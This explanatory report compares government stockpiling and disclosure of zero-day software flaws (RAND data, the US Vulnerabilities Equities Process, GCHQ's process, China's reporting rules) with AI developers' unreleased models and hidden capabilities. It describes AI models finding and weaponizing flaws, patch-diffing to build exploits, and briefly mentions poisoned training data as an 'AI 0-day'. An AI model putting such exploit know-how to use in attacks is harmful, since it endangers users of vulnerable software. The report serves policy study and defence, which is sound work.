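# Zero-Day Stockpiling and Disclosure as an Analogy for Hidden AI Capabilities

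## Zero-days, hidden AI capabilities and the comparison between them

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. Spies, criminals and security researchers look for them. Some report the flaws they find, while others stockpile them, keeping them secret for later use. The US National Security Agency (NSA) stockpiled zero-days for years. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools apparently stolen from the agency, and others could use them immediately.

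AI developers also keep secrets, including unreleased models and unpublished training methods. If these leaked, or if someone else developed the same capabilities independently, outsiders might gain in a day what had taken years to build. The more closely the parts of the two cases match, the more useful the history of zero-days is for understanding that possibility.

### From a flaw to a patched machine

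Every large program contains mistakes. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after thorough review. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A vulnerability is a bug that someone can use to make the software do what its owner does not want, and an exploit is the code or procedure for doing so. A patch is the software maker's fix, sent to users as an update.

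In a hypothetical but typical case, a mail program sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the name of an attachment and never checks that the name fits. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory (a "buffer overflow"). A researcher who notices the missing check has found a bug, but does not yet know whether it is a vulnerability because, as Ablon and Bogart explain, the code may give an outsider no way to use the overflow. If there is a way, the researcher can write an exploit, in this case a message whose attachment name has instructions in its extra bytes, which the recipient's computer then runs. The goal is usually to run one's own code on a remote machine. Once a flaw had been found, the median time to a working exploit in the RAND data was only 22 days.

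At this stage the flaw is called a zero-day because the program's maker has known about it for zero days. Every computer with the mail program is open to attack, even if its owner installs each update the day it appears, so a zero-day is worth more to an attacker than an old flaw.

Suppose the researcher now tells the maker. Programmers reproduce the fault, add the missing check and test that the correction breaks nothing else, which can take weeks or months. Publishing the update then raises the danger for anyone slow to install it, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one, spot the added check and work back to the flaw. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning that it is public and has a patch, but is still open on every machine that lacks the update. Attackers often work out the flaw before users finish updating. Large organisations lose track of where their copies run,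 and small ones may never update, so the fix spreads slowly.

Definitions of "zero-day" vary slightly. Ablon and Bogart count a flaw as a zero-day until the maker publishes a fix, even if the maker already knows about it. The narrower definition, a flaw unknown to the maker, fits stockpiling better because a stockpile loses its value once the maker starts working on a fix. Ablon and Bogart also warn against treating "secret" and "unpatched" as the same thing, since a maker may quietly fix a flaw that never becomes public, and a public flaw may go unfixed for a long time.

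### What the finder can do with it

Instead of reporting the mail flaw, the researcher could have published all the details immediately, which is called full disclosure. Its supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users who know about it can switch the program off, and that makers fix flaws fastest under public pressure. Opponents reply that most users can't use the details to protect themselves until a patch exists, but even unskilled attackers can use them to do harm.

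Coordinated disclosure tries to meet that objection by having the finder tell the maker first and the public later. The maker might never fix the flaw, so many finders set a deadline. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days, and finders commonly shorten the wait to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. Hard cases take longer. For example, researchers held back the details of Meltdown, a flaw in computer processors, for about seven months.

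A finder can also sell the flaw. Some buyers report it to the product's maker, as the Zero Day Initiative has done since 2005. Others buy flaws to use in attacks. Zerodium, a broker that operated from 2015 to 2025, published a price list of $5,000 to $1.5 million per exploit, and governments are among the largest customers. Selling to such a buyer only transfers the choice between using the flaw and reporting it.

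The last option is to keep the flaw secret. In Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, Ablon attributes the difference in approach to incentives. Researchers who work to protect software gain by notifying its maker quickly, while firms that test clients' defences by breaking in have reason to stockpile flaws. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose the flaws it knows about, and officials may consider whether "nobody but us" (NOBUS) could use them.

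Ablon and Bogart single out two quantities for anyone considering keeping a flaw secret: how long it will stay unknown, and how likely someone else is to find it independently (called rediscovery or collision). Who finds it also matters. If a bug hunter working for the software's maker finds it, the flaw gets fixed. A hostile state that finds it can protect its own machines and attack the first holder's citizens, who are still running the vulnerable program because their government didn't disclose the flaw.

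### Three forms of hidden AI capability

A hidden AI capability is something that an AI developer's systems or methods can do but that outsiders either do not know about or cannot use. A capability can therefore be hidden even if it is publicly known. In April 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, the developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected companies, so almost nobody could run it.

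The simplest form of hidden AI capability is an unreleased model. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers test and refine a model for months before release, often while their own staff use it. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defines "internal deployment" as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gave the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months. Besides safety testing, the commentary gives a commercial motive for withholding models, since a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors.

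*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not customers can also buy it. Apollo Research's narrower definition is closer to the idea of a secret stockpile. Only the wider definition covers cases where outsiders have the same model as the developer but don't know what the developer gains from it.

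A secret training method is algorithmic insight, meaning knowledge of how to train or run a model better, so a person can take it out of the building without copying any weights. It gives its holder nothing until someone uses computing power to apply it. A method can also be kept partly secret. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described research groups that published an algorithm's source code but left out either the settings that made it work well or one component of the data processing. It noted that the less a group shares, the more skill and computing power an outsider needs to reach the same result.

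The remaining form is an ability in a released model that nobody has yet drawn out. What a model can do depends partly on its instructions, the software tools around it, and the computing power it uses on each problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that this last factor can raise a model's effective capability far beyond what its training compute would suggest. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports a possible example. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both leading models of the time, to find 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. The case is only suggestive, because the developers may already have guessed that their models could do this. Nobody is keeping this kind of ability secret. Like the missing length check in the mail program before anyone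 noticed it, the ability is already present in every copy.

### What an "AI zero-day" can mean

Writers have joined the words "AI" and "zero-day" in at least three ways, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The oldest use applies vulnerability disclosure to flaws in AI systems themselves. Brundage and colleagues gave an appendix section to responsible "AI 0-day" disclosure. They had in mind inputs designed to make a model misclassify them, training data poisoned to cause errors, and ordinary memory faults in the surrounding code. They asked whether researchers should warn the affected parties before publishing, whom to warn and how long to wait. They also asked what "patching" would mean for an AI system, and whether people should simply presume such systems vulnerable, in which case private warnings would serve no purpose.

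A second use concerns flaws that an AI system finds in ordinary software. Frontier Model Forum dates an early case to the summer of 2024, when an agent built on a language model found and patched a flaw in the SQLite database during a US government challenge. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities ...* reports that by May 2026 Google's threat analysts had confirmed the first known zero-day that an AI system discovered and weaponized and that a criminal then used in a real attack. The flaw let the attacker bypass two-factor authentication.

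This report is about AI capabilities that developers keep private, which need not involve software flaws. AI Frontiers lists designing biological weapons and automating AI research among the abilities that would appear first in internal models.

The last two uses overlap when a private model is good at finding flaws, because its developer then has actual zero-days as well as a system that can find more. Anthropic wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, drew attention to a private company having such powerful exploits. Holding zero-days is not in itself stockpiling, because a stockpiler withholds details in order to use the flaws. Anthropic said it was withholding details under its coordinated disclosure process to give makers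 time to fix the flaws.

### The parts side by side

The table compares a stockpiled zero-day with each form of hidden AI capability. "Distillation" means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

| | Stockpiled zero-day | Unreleased model | Secret training method | Ability not yet drawn out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Holder** | Government agency, broker or criminal group | AI developer | AI developer, and each researcher who knows the method | Nobody knowingly; anyone with access to the model |
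| **Thing held** | Knowledge of a flaw, often with a working exploit | Weights | Algorithmic insight | Unused ability in a model already on the market |
| **Reason for holding** | Spying, attack, security testing, resale | Safety testing, fear of misuse, lead over competitors | Lead over competitors | None; people have overlooked it |
| **Rediscovery** | Another researcher finds the same flaw | Another developer trains a comparable model | Another team arrives at the same method | A user hits on the right instructions, tools or computing budget |
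| **Theft** | Copying the exploit | Copying the weights; distillation gives a partial copy | Reading internal documents or messages | Copying the technique that brings the ability out |
| **Patch** | The maker corrects the code and owners update | Defenders repair or guard whatever the model could attack | As for the model that the method would produce | The developer retrains or restricts the model, if it still controls access |
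| **Disclosure** | Report to the maker, then to the public | Announcement, access for chosen defenders, or general release | Publication, or a confidential report to a regulator | Report to the developer, then to the public |

The "patch" and "disclosure" rows need the most care. A software patch removes the flaw that was stockpiled, whereas with an unreleased model, the repairs are made to the systems it could be used against. Reporting a flaw provides the information needed to fix it, but a developer can announce that an AI capability exists without letting anyone use it, or let a few defenders use it without publishing anything.

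Besides raising questions about AI 0-days, Brundage and colleagues asked in 2018 whether researchers should delay publishing some AI findings for security reasons. They cited as precedent the custom of withholding exploits until the software's maker has had a chance to fix the flaw. They added that companies should not use worries about misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. More recently, Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, has objected that developers alone decide who gets early access to models with strong hacking abilities. It wants common rules settled through public debate, as the rules for vulnerability disclosure were.

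### The argument in numbered steps

The worry that connects the two columns of history and conjecture can be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. **A secret store grows.** The holder adds to it faster than rediscovery, repair or release takes things away.
2. **Outsiders do not prepare.** They build no defences against what they do not know about or cannot examine.
3. **Exclusivity ends.** Sooner or later someone else finds, steals or receives what the holder had.
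4. **The whole store becomes usable at once.** The newcomers can use all of it with little further work.
5. **Therefore** hidden accumulation produces sudden harm, and more of it than if the same things had come out one at a time.

The growth in the first premise depends on the rates of gain and loss. In an invented example, an agency finds 20 flaws a year and each year loses a tenth of its existing stock, because makers happen to fix those flaws or others report them. It holds 20 flaws after one year, 38 after two and about 82 after five. The stock levels off near 200, where yearly losses equal yearly finds, and a higher loss rate would lower that limit. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the stock is the gap between what it can do privately and what outsiders can do, and each public release narrows that gap.

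The second premise almost always holds for software, because makers don't repair flaws that nobody has noticed. For AI, it depends on how institutions behave. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on release policy, argues that a wide gap between internal and public models makes progress more likely to outpace society's ability to understand and react. AI Frontiers suggests that the time before public release could serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the private model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get anything similar. The premise fails to the extent that defenders get that access and have time to act on it.

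Rediscovery, theft, leaks and the holder's own decision to release would each satisfy the third premise, with different amounts of warning. When Anthropic announced its restricted model, Axios cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI was already finishing a similar one, also for a small group of companies. OpenAI's release would end Anthropic's exclusivity, but the public would still not have access to the capability.

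The fourth premise depends mostly on the word "usable". A finished exploit is a small file that runs on an ordinary computer. Stolen weights need specialised hardware, and a stolen method needs a whole training run before it produces anything. If those steps take long enough, other people have time to improve their defences, and any harm comes gradually.

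## How governments decide whether to keep or disclose a software flaw

A government adds to its stockpile of zero-days each time officials keep a flaw they could have reported. In the United States, the NSA for years decided internally which of the flaws it found to report. A committee of agencies now decides under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose current rules the White House published in 2017. Britain published similar rules a year later.

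### From a classified directive to a public charter

In Washington, an "equity" is a stake in a decision, so an agency has an equity in a flaw if disclosing it would help or hurt the agency's work. Officials developed the VEP in 2008 and 2009 under a classified presidential directive on cybersecurity, and its first written rules took effect on 16 February 2010.

According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the agencies bound by the review process failed to carry it out in its early years, between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the newsletter that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that its reviews didn't reach the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy.

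The public learned of the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. The flaw had been in the code since 2012, and researchers found it in 2014. Bloomberg News then reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, denied this, saying the agencies had learned of Heartbleed when everyone else did and would have disclosed such a severe flaw if they had known sooner. To make the denial credible, ODNI revealed the formal process and described it as "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws, but did not mention that most agencies had not been following it.

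The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for the text, and the government released a redacted version in 2016. Critics noticed that only government agencies had seats on the review board and that nobody outside those agencies checked its work. The board had to write an annual report but did not have to show it to Congress. Later that year the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools, and pressure for openness grew. The White House issued a revised charter on 15 November 2017.

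### How one flaw passes through the process

Suppose an NSA analyst, rather than an independent researcher, had noticed the missing length check in the mail program from the previous section. Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the flaw qualifies for review if an agency discovered it after February 2010 and it is not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the software's maker knows about it, so the process covers zero-days in the narrow sense.

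The analyst's agency sends the VEP's executive secretariat a description of the flaw as soon as practicable, with a list of the affected products and a recommendation either to tell the maker ("disseminate") or to keep the flaw secret ("restrict"). The analyst's agency in this case is the NSA, which also runs the secretariat. The charter requires the secretariat to stay neutral and independent.

The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies. Any agency that claims a stake in the decision then has five business days to accept or reject the recommendation. The Treasury might object to secrecy, for example, if banks use the mail program. NSA experts would then have seven business days to meet the objectors and seek a consensus.

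The case next goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if something is urgent. Ten departments and agencies sit on it:

- the Office of Management and Budget
- ODNI
- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Energy Department
- the Defense Department, including the NSA and US Cyber Command
- the Commerce Department
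- the CIA

If the agencies agree, the board approves their recommendation. Otherwise it looks for consensus and votes if it can't reach one. An agency that claimed an interest in the flaw and lost has five business days to contest the result through the National Security Council. The software's maker isn't told about the flaw during the appeal, so delay favours secrecy whichever side appeals.

If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible, and is expected to follow up on the repair. If the decision is to restrict, the board reconsiders that decision every year until the flaw is disclosed, becomes public or stops mattering. An agency that sees someone else using a restricted flaw in an attack must report it immediately, and a new discussion must start by the next business day.

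The board also has options that fall between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can give selected organisations protective advice without describing the flaw, limit how the government uses the flaw, warn allied governments at a classified level, or inform the maker indirectly.

Under these deadlines, a disputed flaw can take 13 business days to reach the board, up to a month to get a hearing, and another 12 business days to reach the maker, for a total of about two months without an appeal. Ablon and Bogart's median time from finding a flaw to a working exploit was 22 days, so the analyst's colleagues could have one well before the vote. The charter's workflow contains no step that suspends use of the flaw in the meantime.

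### What the agencies weigh

The charter groups its criteria under four headings. The table gives the main questions in each.

| Group | Main questions |
|---|---|
| **Defence** | How widely do people use the product, and how much do they rely on its security? How severe is the flaw, and what access does an attacker need? How likely are others to find it? Will the maker fix it, and will users install the fix? Can defenders detect an attack? |
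| **Intelligence, law enforcement and operations** | What has the flaw been worth so far, and what might it be worth later? Does it help against high-priority targets? Is there another way to get the same result? Would disclosure expose sources or methods? |
| **Commerce** | If the government's knowledge of the flaw came out, how would that affect its relations with industry? |
| **International partners** | If that knowledge came out, how would it affect foreign relations? |

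The commercial question covers only the government's standing with companies. Losses that companies might suffer in an attack belong under defence.

Agencies must also consider whether enough people will install a patch to outweigh the help it gives attackers. Suppose a million computers run the mail program and 60% of their owners update promptly. Disclosure leaves 400,000 machines open to anyone who can work back from the patch to the flaw, while secrecy leaves all one million open, but only to someone who finds the flaw independently. If attackers are certain to decode the patch and *p* is the chance that one of them would have found the flaw anyway, secrecy exposes fewer machines on average as long as *p* is below 0.4. This holds only for a short period, because the 400,000 shrinks as slower owners update and *p* rises with every year the flaw stays in the program. A purely defensive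 case for secrecy therefore weakens with time, which is why yearly review makes sense.

The charter gives no weights for combining the answers, though it calls for repeatable methods where practical. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who founded Luta Security, doubts that a reliable formula exists. Even a maker can't easily learn how many resellers have built its faulty component into medical devices or banking machines, she told Zero Day, and an agency outside the company would know less.

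The charter makes disclosure the default unless there is a demonstrable and overriding interest in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. According to the charter, disclosure serves the national interest in the "vast majority of cases".

Sensitive operations and agreements with partners can exclude a flaw from the board's review, and the annex that defines these categories is classified. Agencies report such flaws directly to the board's chair and tell the other members only how many there are. Zero Day gives two examples: flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws shared by a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. Less contentious exclusions include misconfigured devices and flaws that researchers already intend to disclose quickly.

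### The case for keeping some flaws

Sauter (2017), in *Document*, reproduced the White House statement that accompanied the charter, in which the president's cybersecurity coordinator defended keeping some flaws. He argued that exploits produce evidence of crimes and help investigators identify attackers, and that without them the most capable opponents might operate unseen. He compared disclosing every flaw to unilateral disarmament, because criminals and hostile states would keep looking for flaws. He said he knew of no country that disclosed every flaw it found.

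He also wrote that the government can't see which flaws its adversaries have found, so its disclosures are unlikely to close the holes they are using. His argument relies more on this empirical claim than on the comparison with disarmament. If the claim is right, the government loses a tool when it discloses a flaw and does little to disarm anyone else. The argument loses most of its force if the rate of rediscovery is high, meaning that independent finders often arrive at the same flaws.

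The U.S. Government's charter adds that the government did not create these flaws, and that others could still find many more even if it disclosed every one it knew of. It also says that using a flaw is sometimes the only way to discover a larger ongoing intrusion. IPCO's *The Equities Process*, from the office of the commissioner who inspects Britain's intelligence agencies, gives preventing terrorist attacks and identifying people who sexually exploit children as other uses.

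"Nobody but us" (NOBUS) is the principle that a flaw is safe to keep if no rival can exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that only someone with acres of supercomputers could exploit. If no rival had that much computing power, he saw no legal or ethical duty to help fix it. Rare skill, a large budget or physical access to the cables that carry foreign traffic can also make a government the only one able to exploit a flaw.

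NOBUS is a forecast about other people's abilities, and it can fail if rivals improve, computing gets cheaper, or a broker who sold a flaw to one government sells it to another. After a leak, people who could never have built the finished tool can also use it. Critics of the NSA pointed out after the Shadow Brokers' releases that some of the stolen tools needed little skill or equipment, so the underlying flaws could hardly have met the NOBUS test. The charter's closest criterion to NOBUS is how likely others are to discover or acquire knowledge of the flaw.

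### What the critics object to

The NSA finds flaws and uses them for spying, but it also protects government systems from the same kinds of attack and runs the process's secretariat, which keeps the records. If a flaw is in NSA-approved cryptography, the finder must report it to the NSA, which then takes over the submission. This doesn't prove that the agency steers decisions, and the other departments on the board can outvote it, but outsiders can't check how often they do. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how many decisions are unanimous, or how many involve offensive agencies outvoting defensive ones.

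The exception for non-disclosure agreements is harder to defend. According to Zero Day, a seller needs such an agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. The flaws this exception keeps out of review are therefore the ones other buyers are most likely to have. The "nobody but us" assumption is least plausible for these flaws, and a defensive agency would have the most reason to object.

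Few figures are public. For years the government claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws that went through the VEP, but gave no totals. At a 90% rate, it would keep ten flaws secret out of a hundred, or a hundred out of a thousand. The rate also doesn't show how serious the undisclosed flaws are, since an agency could disclose many minor flaws and keep the few that give it the most access.

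The first official count appeared in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Wyden published as the Biden administration was ending. In fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), the government disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public through the process. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the other 10 were flaws the government had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered.

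The page omits the number of flaws that agencies submitted or kept, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from it. The old 90% claim allows a rough check. If the 29 disclosures were at least 90% of that year's new cases, the board kept no more than about three. At three a year, the ten older flaws released in 2023 would equal more than three years of kept flaws. This is possible, since the flaws in the RAND data often survived for about seven years, but the board may also have kept far more than 10% in some earlier years. The calculation leaves out flaws excluded from review.

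The appendix also omits how many of the disclosed flaws makers then patched, which the law requires ODNI to report. ODNI said the number is unknown because the intelligence community doesn't collect it. Yet under the charter, an agency that discloses a flaw is expected to follow up so that the board can judge whether the maker's response was good enough. Either agencies follow up and nobody adds up the results, or they often don't follow up.

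In 2017 the White House coordinator promised annual figures and predicted that they would refute talk of "massive stockpiles". When the newsletter Zero Day covered the 2023 appendix, it was still the only public one, although the reporting requirement reaches back to 2018. That requirement is the only part of the VEP that is law. A president can change the rest if the administration notifies Congress's intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who previously worked on strategy at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default so that agencies would keep flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them.

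### Britain and China

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has its own Equities Process. GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which protects British systems, first published the process on 29 November 2018 and acknowledged that they do not disclose every flaw they find (GCHQ and NCSC, 2018).

Cases go first to a technical panel drawn from the intelligence agencies and then to an Equity Board that can include other departments. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, the board's chair usually comes from the NCSC and answers to the NCSC's chief executive, who also chairs the oversight committee above the board. Officials start from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. They review each decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber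 threats from global community*.

The British process gives defenders more formal power than the American one does, because they chair both deciding bodies. It also keeps the decision closer to a single agency, since the NCSC is part of GCHQ, while the American board routinely includes departments such as Commerce and State.

The other difference is outside inspection. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office is known as IPCO, began overseeing the process at the request of GCHQ's director. In 2019, IPCO made two visits, mostly to learn how the process worked, and recommended changes to how GCHQ makes decisions. That year it also sat in on a board meeting, where an inspector learns things that annual totals don't show. The oversight had no statutory basis until regulations took effect on 8 December 2022.

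The public still sees very little of the process. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported on a parliamentary committee's account of how GCHQ applied it in a case from late 2022. According to the account, GCHQ felt it had "no option" but to act against an unacceptable cybersecurity risk. The committee redacted both the risk and the action.

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The same rules restrict anyone who finds a flaw from publishing details before a fix exists, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

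The American and British processes deal with flaws the state already knows about, while China's rules require private companies to tell the state about flaws they learn of, usually before the flaws are fixed. The rules contain no procedure for deciding whether state hackers may use the reported flaws. A reported flaw is a poor candidate for a long-term stockpile because the product's maker is already working on a fix. It could still be valuable if used quickly, and mandatory reporting would keep supplying new ones. It is much harder to establish how often Chinese agencies use these flaws than to establish that companies must report them.

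### What AI changes in government practice

The VEP depends on flaws arriving slowly enough for people to discuss them. It disclosed 39 in fiscal 2023, or about three a month. According to ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's collaboration software, SharePoint, in April 2026. The VEP wasn't involved, because Microsoft was checking its own code. But the VEP's board meets once a month, and experts are allowed a week or more to argue over each disputed case. An agency using the same model on similar software could bring the board hundreds of cases.

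In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming surge of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to how the United States retains flaws for offensive use. Michael Daniel had found the process largely dormant when he worked in the White House. He and Healey also recall that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose them, so the offensive side does not always prefer secrecy.

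Two months earlier, Healey (2026) had suggested in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that AI may bring back the conditions of the early 2000s, when widespread flaws caused more trouble than deceptive intrusions did. He was working at an investment bank in January 2003 when the SQL Slammer worm spread across the internet, and the bank disconnected for a week to patch its systems. If he is right, the charter's questions about how many people use a product should count for more than they do now.

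AI affects both sides of the disclosure decision. A model that finds a flaw for one agency can find it for another, which makes keeping the flaw secret riskier. Models can also help attackers work out from a patch what it fixed, which makes disclosure riskier for people who update slowly. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts counted 141 flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The analysts attribute most of the growth to n-days (flaws already publicly disclosed) and think attackers may be using AI to turn patches into exploits. In one case, an AI agent built for defence found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were using it within four days of its public disclosure.

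In the same figures, attackers were seen using only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, which suggests that the average disclosure does little harm. But that average is a weak guide for the VEP, because the flaws an intelligence agency wants to keep are likely to be ones other attackers would want too.

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, treats repair as the main problem. In an article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), she argues that AI is exposing decades of poor work by an industry that rushed products to market. She sees growing tension between offensive and defensive interests as AI tools for finding flaws emerge in both the United States and China. She calls for a coordinated national and international effort to patch at scale, with investment in automated repair. One commenter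 on the blog objected that the models mostly find variations on familiar mistakes, so the surge in discovered flaws will shrink once makers have cleared the backlog. This is only a guess, but if it is right, governments could handle the surge by adding staff for a year or two instead of changing their process.

The US government has set up a separate channel for flaws that AI finds. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse created under an executive order and run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department). AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle checks reported flaws, removes duplicates, passes the results to software makers and helps set priorities for patching. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports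 that some experts thought the government's promises were overblown but accepted that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

It is unclear how Gold Eagle fits with the VEP. The VEP charter exempts flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly, so reports to the clearinghouse would probably bypass the board and go straight to software makers. But until the makers fix the flaws, a department that includes the NSA helps run a store of other people's unpatched flaws. Unlike China's rules, the scheme is voluntary and its stated purpose is repair, but it creates a similar temptation.

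The NSA has also reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in offensive cyber operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model. It's unclear whether they take part in live operations. The model could help the agency break into Chinese or Iranian networks. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* noted that Anthropic had been offering Mythos to selected institutions to help them build defences. Both articles rely on the Financial Times report, and neither the NSA nor Anthropic has publicly described the work in any detail.

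The evidence for a defensive test is somewhat better. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official confirmed Mythos had found flaws in classified systems. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had earlier told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all" of them within hours. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026) relays the official's more cautious account, that Mythos identified some flaws within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time.

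The published charter has no separate rule for flaws found with AI, so a flaw that an NSA analyst finds with Mythos should go to review unless one of the usual exceptions applies. But Mythos changes the NOBUS ("nobody but us") judgement. By June 2026 Anthropic had extended access to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to The Decoder, and any of them might use the model on the same program. If the model makes a flaw easy to find for everyone with access, an agency can no longer assume that the flaw is exclusive because it was hard to find.

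The agency does not control the tool, either. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company disabled the models for all customers in response. The NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute, according to a New York Times report cited by Khaleej Times. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives urged the government to lift the order. According to the Associated Press, they wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good", and that many in the group already used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

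## How long a secret stays exclusive before others find it

The "nobody but us" case for keeping a flaw secret depends on how long others take to find it. Once a hostile state has found it too, the government is leaving its own country's machines vulnerable to keep an advantage that state now shares.

Ablon and Bogart divide known flaws into three collections: those that a government and its suppliers hold, those that its adversaries hold, and those that software makers and bug hunters know about. When the government discloses a flaw that an adversary also holds, it takes a weapon away from that adversary. If only the government holds the flaw, it loses a tool by disclosing it and protects people only against those who would have found it later. The case for disclosure over secrecy is therefore stronger the more the government's collection overlaps with its adversaries'.

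A small overlap could mean that flaws are very hard to find. It could also mean that software has so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one protects users very little because attackers will soon find another. Both explanations support keeping flaws secret. The opposing argument is that even a small chance of rediscovery is too great a risk when millions of people run the vulnerable program.

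Rediscovery does happen. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts that Heartbleed lay unnoticed in OpenSSL for years until a Google researcher and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently within a few days of each other. The rate of rediscovery is hard to estimate because people who keep flaws secret don't publish lists of them.

### Evidence from a private stockpile

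RAND got around this problem by persuading an anonymous group that develops exploits, code-named BUSBY, to share its records. Ablon and Bogart treat the group as a stand-in for a state's hacking unit. Its 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, worked against products from 64 vendors, most often Microsoft and Linux. The Intercept (2017) reported that earlier studies had used manufactured data or flaws submitted to bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay for reports of flaws in their products.

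Ablon and Bogart checked what had happened to each flaw by March 2016. Other people had published 75 of them, usually alongside a patch, and BUSBY had published eight itself. Another 66 were still secret and present in current software. Thirteen were in products that nobody maintained any more, so they would never be patched. Programmers had removed 21 by accident while rewriting code, although older versions still contained them. The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

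Ablon and Bogart estimated how long flaws stay secret using survival analysis, a method from medical research for studies that end while some patients are still alive. They applied it to 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and had either become public or were still secret in maintained software. A flaw found in 2010 and still secret in 2016 counts as having lasted at least six years. Averaging the lifetimes of only the published flaws would give too low a figure, because it would leave out those still secret, including the longest-lived.

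The median flaw in this group stayed secret for 5.07 years. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The study's best-known figure, a mean life of 6.9 years, also depends on a guess about how long the flaws that were still secret would remain so. Ablon and Bogart made that guess by fitting a curve that assumes a flaw has the same risk of exposure every year. Their 95% confidence interval for the mean was 5.4 to 8.8 years.

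*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* divides the 14 years into one-year windows and measures what share of the stock of flaws had become public by the end of each window. It removes those flaws before measuring the next window. The median loss was 5.76% a year, which it rounds down to about 5.7%. For 90-day windows, the median was 0.87%.

Agencies would like to know which flaws will last, but Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant differences in lifespan by type of flaw, operating system, kind of exploit, or whether the code was open or closed source. With so few exposed flaws in each category, they could have missed a real difference. Until someone finds one, officials have little basis for treating a flaw as exclusive because of its type.

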